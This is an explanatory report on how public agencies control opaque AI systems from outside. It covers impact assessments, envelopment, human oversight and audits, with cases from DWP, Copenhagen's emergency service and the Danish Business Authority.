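# Practical control mechanisms for AI systems in the public sector

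## Why do public agencies need to control AI systems from the outside?

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to pay benefits, look for fraud, answer questions from the public and draft documents. They are accountable for how these systems affect people. Yet often nobody, including the engineers who built the system, can follow how it turns a particular input into an output. Much of the practical work on this problem therefore concerns external controls, which can work without an explanation of what happens inside the system. These controls include limits on what the system receives and may do, review by staff, audits, impact assessments, public registers, and ways for affected people to object.

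Nearly every rich country now faces this problem. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed 36 of them on digital government. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (OECD, 2026) reports that 35 of the 36 used AI in at least one area of government. Agencies used it for internal processes in 31 countries (86%, up from 70% in the 2023 survey) and for public services in 27 (75%, up from 67%). Only 13 countries used it in policymaking. About 64% used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), most often to help civil servants draft and search. These counts are rough because a single system anywhere in a government is enough to count the country, Germany and the United States did not take part, and the answers mostly describe 2023 and 2024. Use is almost certainly wider now.

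### Four kinds of system

"AI" covers quite different kinds of systems, and what an agency can control depends on which kind it has. The OECD analysed 200 government uses for *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* and found that rule-based systems were long established, machine learning was used in selected places and the use of generative AI was still limited.

In rule-based systems, which are the simplest to describe, people write out the conditions and a program applies them. Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, awards child benefit and the maternity grant this way. It automates a decision only when the facts are beyond dispute and the law settles the result, and it rules out machine learning (software that derives its own rules from data) for automated decisions. Each decision includes a note that it was automatic and instructions for appealing. Finnish law leaves Kela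 little choice about how it automates decisions. According to Job Market Finland, the state's online employment service, the Administrative Procedure Act permits automated decisions only where the matter needs no case-by-case judgement or an official has already made that judgement. The authority must write the processing rules beforehand, based on the applicable law.

A predictive model gets its rule from past cases instead. Engineers give a program many old files and their outcomes, and the program finds the combination of features that best separates the outcomes. It then returns a score for each new file. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses such a model on advances of Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people out of work or on low incomes. A new claimant who cannot wait for the first payment may ask for up to the full amount early. DWP's *Universal Credit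 Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a classifier that estimates the probability that such a request is fraudulent.

General-purpose language models usually come from outside the agency. A company trains the model on a very large body of text rather than for a particular office task, and the agency adapts it with its own instructions and documents. On 14 May 2026 the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) officially launched GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from 80,000 pages of official guidance. It uses the same model as Claude, the chatbot of the US company Anthropic, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in the seven weeks of quiet release before the launch. GDS has set fairly tight limits on the service, which does not attempt to give advice,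 filters out personal information and tells users when to check the original guidance.

An AI agent can take actions as well as produce answers. A person sets a goal, and the system plans how to reach it and uses other software along the way. In Ukraine, users of the state's Diia app can type that they need a residency certificate, and the assistant, Diia.AI, generates the document in minutes. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, in *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), presents it as the world's first national AI agent. It runs on Google's Gemini model and is still in open beta. What it can do is limited for now. When a driver gets a traffic fine, the assistant sends a notice and a payment link, but the driver still has to make the payment.

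A service can also start working in a different way while keeping its name. According to the roadmap entry for its *GOV.UK app*, GDS plans a version of GOV.UK Chat for March 2027 that works in "agentic loops", with an architecture that lets GDS add further agentic capabilities. Controls that suit a system that only answers questions will need to be reviewed then.

Researchers often ignore these distinctions. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that 50 of them (55%) gave too little detail to identify the kind of system under study. It also found that 31% used one kind of system to motivate the work but examined another, and that 41% drew at least one conclusion broader than their evidence. If anything, these percentages are too low, because a second reader could remove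 the first reader's criticisms but not add any. The second reader knew which passages the first had flagged, so the check was not blind.

The review uses five classes because it separates predictive models whose learned rule an expert can inspect from those whose rule is hard to inspect. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania is inspectable. It scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors. An auditor can read those weights but would find nothing comparable in a deep neural network.

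Findings from one setting may not apply in another. A study of a chatbot whose every answer a clerk can check is little help to an agency in understanding an agent that works across several databases without anyone reading each step. None of the 91 papers studied agents empirically, while 19 dealt with predictive models that cannot be inspected and 11 with general-purpose models. Readers therefore need to know which type of system was studied to interpret a claim that human oversight of "AI" succeeds or fails.

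### Where opacity comes from

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity, each of which needs a different remedy: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill among the people affected, and the way machine learning works at the scale where it becomes useful.

DWP's record is an example of opacity caused by secrecy. The department withheld the model's architecture, its training data and how often it runs, citing the law-enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, presumably so that fraudsters cannot learn what to avoid. Outsiders cannot tell from the record whether the model is a simple formula or too complex for anyone to understand, though DWP's own analysts may understand it well. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity, at least for readers with the skill to use the information. Most claimants and many judges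 would not understand the code, but training or an expert witness can help.

Neither disclosure nor training removes the opacity that comes from a system's complexity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a machine-learning system is typically opaque even to experts, who may not know what pattern it has found. A system is opaque in this strict sense when people cannot in practice follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to it. Engineers can construct explanations afterward, but Rystrøm and colleagues point out that these are approximations and do not trace the actual path. A language model will also produce a fluent explanation on request, but it may not match the process that produced the answer.

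When an agency buys a general-purpose model, it faces both secrecy and complexity. The supplier controls the training data and the design, and even full access would not make the model understandable. The agency may then be tempted to rely on the supplier's general test scores. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot without enough testing on local rules, and it wrongly told businesses that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

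Agencies should sometimes stick to systems people can read, as Kela does, but they still need outside checks. Readable models struggle with images and free text, and no supplier offers a language model that an official could check line by line. Readable systems can also fail. Florida, Texas and California ran benefit platforms on hand-written rules, and the failures typically arose because the software contained incorrectly coded rules or distorted the policy. Even a correctly coded rule can have unintended effects. One that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, an example from Rystrøm and colleagues, may discriminate against women who took maternity leave. Reading the rule is a poor way to discover this, so someone has to check from the outside by looking at whom the agency turns away.

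### What an agency has to answer for

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about government, so Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, proposed a narrower meaning. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars would drop the possibility of consequences from the definition, but Bovens keeps it because without it an official is merely supplying information. The consequences need not be formal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failing and leave parliament to apply the pressure. In a later paper, *Two Concepts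 of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this mechanism, to which controls on AI systems mainly belong, from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise in a conscientious official.

Under this definition, publication alone does not amount to accountability, so a register of AI systems helps only if some forum reads it and asks questions. The actor also has to be the agency or one of its officials, because a model cannot have a duty to explain or face consequences for a bad explanation. An agency can explain much of its own conduct without examining the model's internals, including why it chose the system, what data went in, how it tested the results, and what its staff did with them. It is harder to say whether that is enough for the person who received the refusal.

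States need this control more than most businesses do. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) observes that governments control access to benefits, licences, emergency services and justice, and that few other organisations shape daily life as much. People who distrust a benefit office's model can't apply to another state, as they could try another bank if they distrusted its credit model. The state also has powers to compel people, such as taxing them, recovering debts and taking children into care. *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations* links the growth of official data collection to the growth of welfare programmes, because deciding who qualifies for a student grant, social housing or a pension requires detailed knowledge of the applicants. Applicants who would rather not provide this information usually have to go without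 the support.

An agency must also act within its legal powers, and administrative law in most democracies requires it to give reasons for consequential decisions, partly so that the people affected can contest them. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair showed how much damage follows when these protections fail. The case for strict control depends on what an agency uses a system for. The stakes are lower with GOV.UK Chat, for example, because it compels nobody and a person who dislikes it can read the guidance instead.

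### Controls before, during and after use

The controls act at different times. Before use, an agency can write an impact assessment, which estimates whom the system may affect, how, and which safeguards it needs. While the system runs, an envelope sets limits on its training data, inputs, outputs, function and boundaries, and people provide human oversight by correcting, overriding or stopping it when needed. Afterwards, people independent of the builders audit the system against stated criteria, and the person affected can appeal.

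Suppose a woman has just claimed Universal Credit and asks for an advance to cover her rent. DWP should have worked out how its model might affect people in her position before her request arrives. It has published little on this. Under "impact assessments" in the public record, the department says there are minimal concerns of discrimination or unfair treatment and links to a fairness assessment for April 2024 to March 2025. The model was already in use by then. An earlier assessment may exist, but she cannot check it in that record.

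The model receives her claim data in real time and returns a probability of fraud. It cannot refuse her request. If it does not mark the request as high risk and no other fraud control intervenes, the payment can go through automatically. A high-risk request goes to a case worker, an official who handles individual files, to review the available information and decide. DWP does not show the case worker the risk score or reveal that the model sent the file, and it mixes in a control group of other requests. This guards against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, because staff cannot defer to advice they never see. For high-risk requests that staff approve, the median delay is one day longer than for automatic approvals. DWP also states that a human makes all payment decisions, but this is hard to reconcile with automatic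 approvals and seems to be true only of refusals.

The precaution disadvantages the claimant, because a case worker who turns her down cannot tell her that a model picked out her file. She can appeal like any other claimant or ask for an advance again, but DWP has no separate procedure for disputes about the model.

DWP checks the model's results and reports that it is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample. This comparison is fairer than most because staff do not know which requests the model flagged, but the record does not give the underlying rates, which could be low. If staff rejected 2 in every 100 random requests, for instance, they would reject about 6 in every 100 that the model flagged, and the other 94 people would have waited unnecessarily. In a letter to Parliament, DWP put the direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from around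 7,000 requests that staff rejected. In 2024–25 alone, it paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion.

DWP also runs the fairness assessment itself. A statistical disparity can prompt it to retrain the model, but it also weighs the scale of the fraud and the safeguards in place when deciding whether to keep the model running. That may be a sensible way to decide, but the department is still assessing itself, and under Bovens's definition it would need to justify the result to somebody else.

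For other kinds of system, the main controls come at different stages. Officials exert most of their control over Kela's automated decisions when they write the rules, before the first case. An agent may have acted on several databases by the time anyone checks the finished result, so Rystrøm and colleagues emphasize monitoring and intervention while it runs.

Governments have adopted AI systems faster than they have adopted controls for them. In the OECD survey, 14 of 36 countries (39%) required a risk assessment before deployment and 11 (31%) audited systems afterwards. Eight (22%) had feedback or complaint mechanisms for citizens, though ordinary rights of appeal exist alongside these, and six (17%) kept an open register. Many governments said further measures were in preparation. The OECD suggests that checks before deployment may be more common because they fit into existing approval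 and purchasing routines. Those checks cannot detect drift, which is a change in a system's data or performance after it goes live. Detecting drift requires monitoring and later audits.

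## What is envelopment, and when does it make an opaque system acceptable?

Envelopment means that an agency sets known limits around a software system and accepts that it cannot explain what happens inside it. The idea comes from industrial robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space its arm can reach. Factories paint stripes around that space to keep people out, so the robot doesn't need to be able to recognise people.

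### From success to acceptability

The philosopher Luciano Floridi borrowed the term "envelopment" to explain how machines had become so useful while remaining, in his view, quite unintelligent. People had adapted the machines' surroundings to suit them. A dishwasher can clean plates because its envelope, a closed box, holds them in place. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) thought this was happening well beyond kitchens and factories. He argued that if driverless vehicles were having less trouble getting around, it was because their surroundings had come to suit their limited abilities.

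Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, took Floridi's account of when machines succeed and used it to say when people should accept them. Suppose someone told a humanoid robot to wash the dishes. It would keep meeting objects nobody had planned for, and it might mistake a tablet computer for a plate or scrub a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush. Its owner might also expect it to sweep up broken glass, because "wash the dishes" is a vague instruction. Explaining the robot's reasoning would solve neither problem, but using a closed box with a fixed task instead would solve both.

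Robbins thinks that the debate about opaque systems has focused on making algorithms explainable and neglected the prior question of which decisions an opaque algorithm may make. His main example is a program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or not. Nobody can say how it classifies a photograph, but everyone can know its training data, its inputs and its possible outputs. If it outperforms dermatologists, Robbins sees no need for an explanation. He holds, however, that a refused loan or a prison sentence requires reasons. That exception matters to public agencies because refusing a benefit seems similar to refusing a loan.

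### Why narrower surroundings make control easier

The theory behind envelopment comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) measures a thing's variety by the number of different states it can be in. If a press photographer has to photograph twenty subjects that differ in distance and light, the camera needs at least twenty settings, or some pictures will come out badly.

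Ashby proves the general point with a game. One player picks a disturbance, the other picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. If no response ever produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, the number of different outcomes can't fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With nine disturbances and three responses, the second player must put up with at least three outcomes, even if only one of them is wanted. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction:

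V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

This is the law of requisite variety. Under this law, only differences that call for different treatment count. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler knows that one of three guests is coming to dinner and has only whisky, gin and sherry in the cellar. Two of the possible guests would drink sherry and the third would drink gin, so those two bottles are enough whichever guest comes.

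A system can stay in control by responding to each disturbance or by passively buffering itself against disturbances. A fencer needs an answer to every thrust, while a tortoise's shell reduces the effect of all sorts of bites and blows to almost nothing without any skill on the tortoise's part. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term for this buffering from the right-hand side of the law's formula. It also notes that a popular version of the law leaves out buffering and is false in general. That version says a controller always needs at least as much variety as its surroundings, but a bacterium, for example, survives in a complicated world with only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements.

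An envelope limits the disturbances a system has to handle. Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* that the stripes on a factory floor simplify a robot's surroundings until its limited repertoire is enough. An agency does something similar when it lets a program process only one type of form. The law of requisite variety gives the agency a reason to expect narrowing to help, but it doesn't determine how narrow to go, because nobody can count all the circumstances in which people apply for housing support.

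### The five things to know

Robbins lists five properties that people must know before they can set sensible limits. The right-hand column of the table applies them to a model that Copenhagen's emergency service tested on its calls, using the description in Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*

| Property | What the agency must know | The Copenhagen model |
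|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which past cases the system learned from, and whom they leave out | Recorded calls to the 112 emergency line |
| Inputs | What data reach the system in use, and in what combination | The live conversation between caller and call handler |
| Outputs | Everything the system can return or do | An alert, or no alert |
| Function | What the system is for, and so what counts as success | Helping call handlers to recognise cardiac arrest |
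| Boundaries | The situations in which the system should operate | Emergency calls to that service, in Danish |

People easily confuse boundaries with inputs. A robot vacuum cleaner and a robot that guides blind people through a city might carry the same camera. The vacuum cleaner stays on one floor of one home, which its owner can check for problems beforehand. Nobody can do that for a city, so the guide robot's possible inputs are unlimited even though its sensors are ordinary.

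A system's function can also differ from its outputs. A driverless car's function is to get from one place to another, while its outputs are the individual turns, accelerations and stops. Testers need to know the function to measure success, and the outputs to work out what harm the car could do on the way.

A system can safely have loose limits on one aspect, such as its inputs, if another, such as its outputs, is tightly limited. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, can only produce legal moves, so Robbins points out that even feeding it security-camera footage from all over the world would do no harm. A machine that swings hammers at random has dangerous outputs, so it should operate only in a sealed arena. Agencies should therefore limit a system that accepts free text from the public to a few harmless outputs, and limit the inputs of a system that can stop a payment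 to a short list of verified facts.

Knowing what data a system was trained on also helps people judge whether limiting its use is enough. Developers trained early skin-cancer classifiers mostly on fair-skinned patients, and the programs did poorly on darker skin. A clinic that knows this can test the program first or restrict it to patients for whom it works well. But if the data for a predictive policing program are biased against African Americans, Robbins argues that developers should fix the data or police forces should drop the program, because no limit on its use would fix the problem.

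Knowing all this does not by itself restrict a system, so Asatiani and colleagues recast the five properties as methods an organisation can use. For example, an organisation might set a boundary by letting a program analyse faces only in photographs taken in good light.

It also matters who has the knowledge. When Robbins complains that "we" are in the dark, he means consumers, policymakers, lawyers and academics. DWP may well have a complete envelope for its Universal Credit advances model, but it withholds the training data, so a claimant's lawyer can't tell whether it does.

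### A model that monitors emergency calls

Robbins's main worked example is a model that analyses live emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The model either gives an alert or does not, and the patient either is or is not in cardiac arrest, so there are four possible outcomes. A correct alert may save a life. A false alert may send an ambulance unnecessarily. If there is no alert and no arrest, the call continues as it would have without the model. The worst outcome is an arrest without an alert, but Robbins argues that the consequences are then the same as if the service had never had the model.

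The approach is attractive because anyone can draw up this list without knowing how the model works. But the list doesn't show how often each outcome occurs, and someone has to measure that before an official can judge whether the risk is worth taking. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) measured these frequencies in Copenhagen over 16 months. The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest. It detected 85.0% of the arrests, while the call handlers recognised 77.5%. Only 17.8% of its alerts were right, compared with 55.8% of the handlers' own judgements that a patient was in arrest. These rates imply that the model missed roughly 170 arrests and gave more than 4,000 false alerts.

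If the handlers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and upgraded another 1,519 calls to a full emergency response. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised, and it would have increased ambulance dispatches by 2.7%. The extra responses seem justified when ambulances are idle, but much less so on a busy night.

In practice, the handlers mostly carried on as before. The researchers randomly chose whether to show or suppress each alert and compared calls about confirmed arrests. Handlers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could easily be chance, and they were no faster with the alert. Hildt suggests they may have hesitated because an unexplained alarm gave them no way to judge whether it was right. The many false alarms could also be the reason, and no study has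 investigated this. If Hildt is right, envelopment has a weakness that Robbins does not discuss. Somebody usually has to act on the output, and knowing the five properties doesn't help that person decide whether to believe a particular alert.

Robbins's claim that callers are no worse off when the system misses a cardiac arrest holds only if handlers listen as carefully as before. Once handlers expect an alert for every arrest, they may be reassured when none comes (a form of automation bias) and miss an arrest they would otherwise have recognised.

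The Copenhagen trial can't show whether this happens. The researchers randomised only calls that the model had flagged, so they never compared calls where it missed the arrest, and the handlers hardly relied on it. Staff elsewhere do respond to such tools. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (2026) reports a trial of a risk score for less urgent patients. Dispatchers put the sickest patient first, as judged by a standard clinical measure, in 68.3% of cases with the score and 62.5% without it. The effect was modest and only just statistically significant.

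Several details from Copenhagen suggest that relying on the model would be risky. The servers were too small for the load, so the model processed only three quarters of the calls, and handlers could not tell whether it was running unless an alert appeared. It also had difficulty with callers who had accents, spoke dialects or did not speak Danish. According to *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), the model analyses the handler's questions as well as the caller's answers, so a handler who asks less because the tool is there would give it less to analyse.

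Some evidence favours deferring to the model. Hildt reports that the handlers and the model missed the same patients and that the model missed fewer. If that pattern held, handlers who deferred to the model completely might recognise more arrests overall than they do now. But the finding comes from handlers who were still listening for arrests themselves, and deferring to the model doesn't help people who call while the server is down. An emergency service could reduce the danger cheaply by showing handlers when the model is off and regularly checking how many arrests they catch that the model didn't flag.

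### Objections and limits

In the emergency example, the missed cardiac arrests looked harmless because Robbins assessed the model alone. Robbins's reply to another objection supports a broader assessment. Critics can ask which of a modern system's many algorithms counts as "the machine". A driverless car might have one program that counts the passengers, which is easy to envelop, and dozens of others that feed the steering. Robbins replies that regulators must judge the car as a whole, because the passenger experiences the turns and the braking. The manufacturer, as the user of the components, should know the same five things about each of them. By that standard, an assessment of an emergency service should cover the model together with the handler and the rules for sending ambulances.

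Others object that strict limits will stifle innovation. Elon Musk said in 2016 that critics of self-driving cars were "killing people" by delaying a technology that would save lives. Robbins concedes that envelopment would have ruled out Tesla's Autopilot and would also exclude general AI, but answers that the successful systems, such as spam filters, fraud detection and programs that read X-rays, are already enveloped. They can stay black boxes, so society keeps their benefits. This reply is incomplete because Musk could agree that enveloped systems are useful, and it leaves open how much good the excluded ones might do.

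Robbins, writing in 2019, thinks regulators should not accept two kinds of system that are hard to envelop. With the first kind, nobody knows enough to set the limits. In 2018, for example, an Amazon Echo speaker misheard a couple's private conversation as a series of commands and sent a recording of it to one of the husband's employees. Owners could not work out which sounds might set it off again. With the second kind, the limits are clear but too expensive or unrealistic to impose. Robbins puts driverless cars in this group because a proper envelope would keep pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers off the road.

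Robbins's standard seems too strict. In the emergency example, he compares the model with a service that lacks it, but he drops that comparison in the dilemma. Human drivers and triage nurses also face unlimited inputs, and they make fatal mistakes. Robbins grants that a robot sorting patients in a hospital might do less harm than people do, but says this is nearly impossible to prove, especially before use. Researchers in Copenhagen gathered evidence in stages. They tried the model on recorded calls, then ran it live and showed its alerts in only half of the flagged cases. An agency could do the same with a system that has a leaky envelope, at least where staff can catch its errors during the trial. Elsewhere in the paper, Robbins is more lenient and says that a machine with unlimited inputs may be usable if people know its inputs are unlimited.

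Robbins acknowledges that an envelope has limits. A laboratory could know all five properties of a machine for designing a superbug, so people have to decide separately whether a machine's function is morally acceptable. An enveloped machine may also be "spectacularly bad" at its job. Stating its function tells evaluators what to measure, but they still have to test how well it performs. An envelope also wouldn't capture slower effects on society. Robbins gives the example of guns, whose workings and controls people understand very well. Documenting an envelope therefore makes an agency's system easier to test and debate, but the agency still has to test the system and justify its use.

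### Is opacity worth accepting in the first place?

Robbins tolerates opacity because he believes that opaque systems perform better. Asatiani and colleagues describe the usual form of this belief, a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. People can follow a linear regression or a small decision tree, but a deep neural network often predicts better. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, makes a tree model more accurate but much harder to explain. An organisation that insists on explanations must then accept less accurate predictions. With envelopment, it can instead choose the more accurate model and use limits to contain the risk.

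The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the premise. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or number of convictions, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once analysts have prepared the data properly. In one of her examples, from American criminal justice, three short rules using age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula. She expects similar results elsewhere because many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well, so there is a good chance, though no guarantee, that at least one is simple enough for people to understand. Rudin acknowledges that finding such a model can take considerable computing and expert effort.

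Rudin's objection changes when an agency should use envelopment, but does not rule it out. An agency gains nothing by accepting opacity if a readable model works as well, so it should first try to build a readable one and compare the two on its own cases. The objection is strongest against scores built from claim records, the sort of data benefit offices hold. It is weaker against models that work on images or panicked phone calls, where the raw data are pixels and sounds and the useful features are hard to name. A readable model also needs limits, because it can be just as wrong about people it was not built for.

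### Fitting people to the machine

Floridi worried that technologies might reshape our surroundings and then "constrain us to adjust to them" because nothing else would work, a concern separate from accuracy. He returned to it in a later talk, *Enveloping the World*, asking whether technologies would empower people or force them to fit in. Robbins agrees that an envelope can itself be unethical. If governments rebuilt roads for driverless cars, for example, people who could not afford one might be left with the crumbling roads that remained.

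Public agencies have an unusual power here, because the surroundings of a program that processes claims include the law, and governments can rewrite the law. Denmark set out to do this in 2018 with what it calls digital-ready legislation. Plesner and Justesen (2022), in *The Double Darkness of Digitalization*, studied the policy through official documents and 19 interviews, which they held between 2017 and 2019 with public managers, lawyers and technical specialists. Ministries drafting a bill must consider seven principles:

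- simple and clear rules
- digital communication with citizens
- the possibility of full or partial automation
- uniform concepts and shared public data
- data security
- use of existing public IT systems
- effective digital control

They must also report on these in a compulsory section of the bill, which the government's digitisation agency checks.

The agency gives the state pension as an example of a suitable law. Entitlement depends on facts such as age, citizenship and country of residence, which the authorities already hold in registers, so a program can do most of the processing. The agency contrasts this with social work, where the law relies on professional judgement. Basing decisions on registered facts is enveloping in Floridi's sense, though it mainly serves rule-based programs that anyone with the skill can read. In that respect Denmark's approach avoids opacity altogether,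 because deciding a pension from a few such facts doesn't require a neural network.

Simplifying the law does not simplify people's lives. Stripes on a factory floor work because people can stay outside them, but someone with an unusual family or work history still needs an income and can't stay outside the benefit system. If the rules recognise fewer kinds of case, that person gets a decision designed for someone in different circumstances. In Ashby's terms, the office faces the same variety of disturbances with fewer responses. The remedy is a way out of the automated process. Kela provides this by automating only the clear-cut cases and leaving the rest to officials. The Danish principles also allow for it, since ministries are meant to consider partial as well as complete automation. Plesner and Justesen studied how officials draft laws and did not follow any claimants, so their work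 can't show whether anyone lost out.

Plesner and Justesen's study shows how hard it can be to find out who set a system's limits. Ministry lawyers under deadline pressure tended to regard digitalisation as someone else's job. Developers, who wanted a system that ran smoothly, asked whether the ministry could change the law a little. A mathematician described meeting a government representative about every ten days to settle the details of a model, including choices about data that would affect how offices treated people. One legal expert recalled a large system that produced unlawful results, and thought its designers had assumed that the suppliers or the legal department had the matter under control. Plesner and Justesen found no sign of bad faith. But accountability in Bovens's sense requires an identifiable actor, and for some of these choices it was hard to identify one.

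## How did the Danish Business Authority constrain its AI systems?

The Danish Business Authority has about 700 staff, keeps a register of roughly 809,000 companies, and receives about 292,000 annual statements a year. Its staff check these filings for mistakes and fraud, and in 2017 it set up a Machine Learning Lab to help them. Asatiani and colleagues studied eight of the lab's projects to see how envelopment, which earlier authors had discussed only in theory, works in practice.

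Between August 2018 and October 2020, the researchers held 21 interviews with 14 people. Nine of them worked in the lab that built the models, and none represented a company that the models had assessed. One of the researchers, Per Rådberg Nagbøl, also spent about every other workday at the agency and kept field diaries going back to September 2017. The team checked the lab's code to confirm which model each project used. Nobody at the agency was following Robbins. The researchers noticed the resemblance only after two rounds of analysis, and then used Robbins's five categories to sort their findings.

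The researchers call the agency's approach sociotechnical envelopment because each limit combined software with a way of organizing people. In *How To Realize Efficiency From AI Without Compromising Control and Safety*, Penttinen describes it as arranging people, processes, data flows and technical architecture around a model.

### Who did what

Case workers at the Danish Business Authority usually proposed the tasks for AI models. Data scientists in the agency's lab then built a prototype with them. A steering committee reviewed the prototype and documents such as an evaluation plan, then decided whether to put the model into use. Outside consultants built and maintained the working version. Once a model was running, the case workers had to judge whether its results were correct and make sure it was retrained when necessary. The agency hired its own data scientists both to save money and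 to keep the knowledge in-house.

Plesner and Justesen found it hard to identify who had set a system's limits. This is easier at the Danish Business Authority, at least in principle. The committee is responsible if it approves a model too early, and the case workers are responsible for noticing if the model's results get worse. The handover to consultants may be a weak point, because the people who run the software did not design the model.

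### The limits on each model

Anyone founding a company in Denmark has to submit a signed document. The agency's Signature model, a neural network, estimates the probability that an image of the document contains a handwritten signature, a digital one or none. When an outside tester gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, the model classified the picture as a signed document. The lab had trained it only on scans and photographs of black-and-white documents, so its output for anything else was unpredictable. The lab then added a filter that removes images of anything other than a paper document. Robbins wants people to know a system's boundaries before they use it, but the lab discovered this one by accident.

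The lab also gave each model a small job. The models are only loosely connected, so a wrong result in one is less likely to spread to the others, and staff can contain it quickly if it does.

About 160 rules check annual statements when companies file them. Some check the file format, while others check the accounts, for instance whether assets and liabilities match. "Full-stop" rules block a filing until the company corrects the error. Guidance rules only warn the company that most people fill in the statement differently, and it can carry on. Asatiani and colleagues count these rules among the limits on AI, but the rules mainly limit what companies can file. Any benefit to the models is indirect, through cleaner data.

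The agency ruled out online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting itself to new cases while in use. Its models stay the same until staff retrain them, so biased new data can't change them unnoticed. But a fixed model goes out of date. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020), an earlier article on the same agency, quotes a case worker who remembered a wave of fraud among bakeries. Those companies had since moved on to selling flowers or making computers, so looking for bakeries was no longer useful.

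Data scientists therefore meet case workers regularly to review results and plan retraining. The meetings take a lot of time, but one case worker said that training a model and seeing its output had made it much easier to understand. The case workers also helped with the original data. One data scientist described a set of about 6,000 labelled documents, some of which the lab kept aside for testing after asking specialists whether they gave an accurate picture.

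For its ID Verification project, the lab used existing software called PassportEye to read the machine-readable strip on identity documents. The results were very bad at first because people photographed their documents in any light and at any angle. Rotating the images before processing made the results more reliable. The data scientist who described this thought relying on software the lab had not written was one of the riskier parts of the work.

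Most of the models return a probability, which case workers use to decide where to look first. For some models the lab suggests a threshold for raising an alert, and case workers can raise or lower it. They can also mute a model. They once muted one because they found its output useless, and the lab took it down for retraining. A team leader said this power had helped a lot in getting staff to accept the models. Changing a threshold is also a small policy decision, since a higher one gives case workers fewer companies to investigate and lets more offenders through.

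### Why a neural network could check signatures

When the Signature model flags a document, a case worker checks the page for a signature. If the founder calls to ask why the agency rejected the document, the case worker can say "I have looked at the document. It is not signed." The case worker doesn't need to explain the model's variables, because the law requires a signature and anyone can confirm that it is missing by looking at the page.

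This suggests a way around Robbins's view that opaque systems should not make decisions that call for reasons. An opaque model can help with such a decision if it only points to something that a person can then confirm and give as the reason. The 2020 article sets three conditions for using a black box:

- its opacity adds very little risk to people's wellbeing
- no law requires the agency to explain how it works
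- its effects stay inside a bounded internal process, and people control its output

To detect fraud among newly registered companies, the lab chose gradient boosting over a deep neural network, which it considered too complex to explain. It wanted to be able to tell case workers which factors mattered most. The 2020 article calls the chosen model explainable, but this is an overstatement because boosting makes a decision tree much harder to explain.

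It is less clear how much the case workers check. According to the 2021 paper, a case worker always verifies a decision suggested by a customer-facing model. According to the 2020 article, staff using the Signature model check the documents it flags as incomplete and those for which it has low confidence. Documents with an apparently valid signature go on to the next stage. Suppose 1,000 documents arrive and 100 lack a signature. If the model flags 95 of those and 20 signed ones, case workers check 115 documents and can clear the 20 false alarms in seconds. The other five unsigned documents go on to the next stage unless the model had low confidence in its result. The toy animal was an error of this kind, and founders have no reason to complain when their unsigned documents are accepted.

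### Tasks without an easy check

Few of the other projects involve anything as simple as looking for a signature. The table lists all eight projects. Two use a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Asatiani and colleagues did not test how well staff could check the outputs, so the last column is based only on the nature of each task.

| Project | What the software returns | Type of model | What a person could check it against |
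|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Whether a founding document is signed | Neural network | The page itself |
| ID Verification | Text from an identity document | PassportEye | The photograph |
| Sector Code | Probabilities for each industry code | Neural network | The company's description of its activities |
| Auditor's Statement | Probability of violations in asset valuations | Random forest | The auditor's text, with accounting knowledge |
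| Land and Buildings | Probability of breaches of accounting policy | Random forest | The stated policies, with accounting knowledge |
| Company Registration | Probability of fraud | Gradient boosting | The findings of an investigation |
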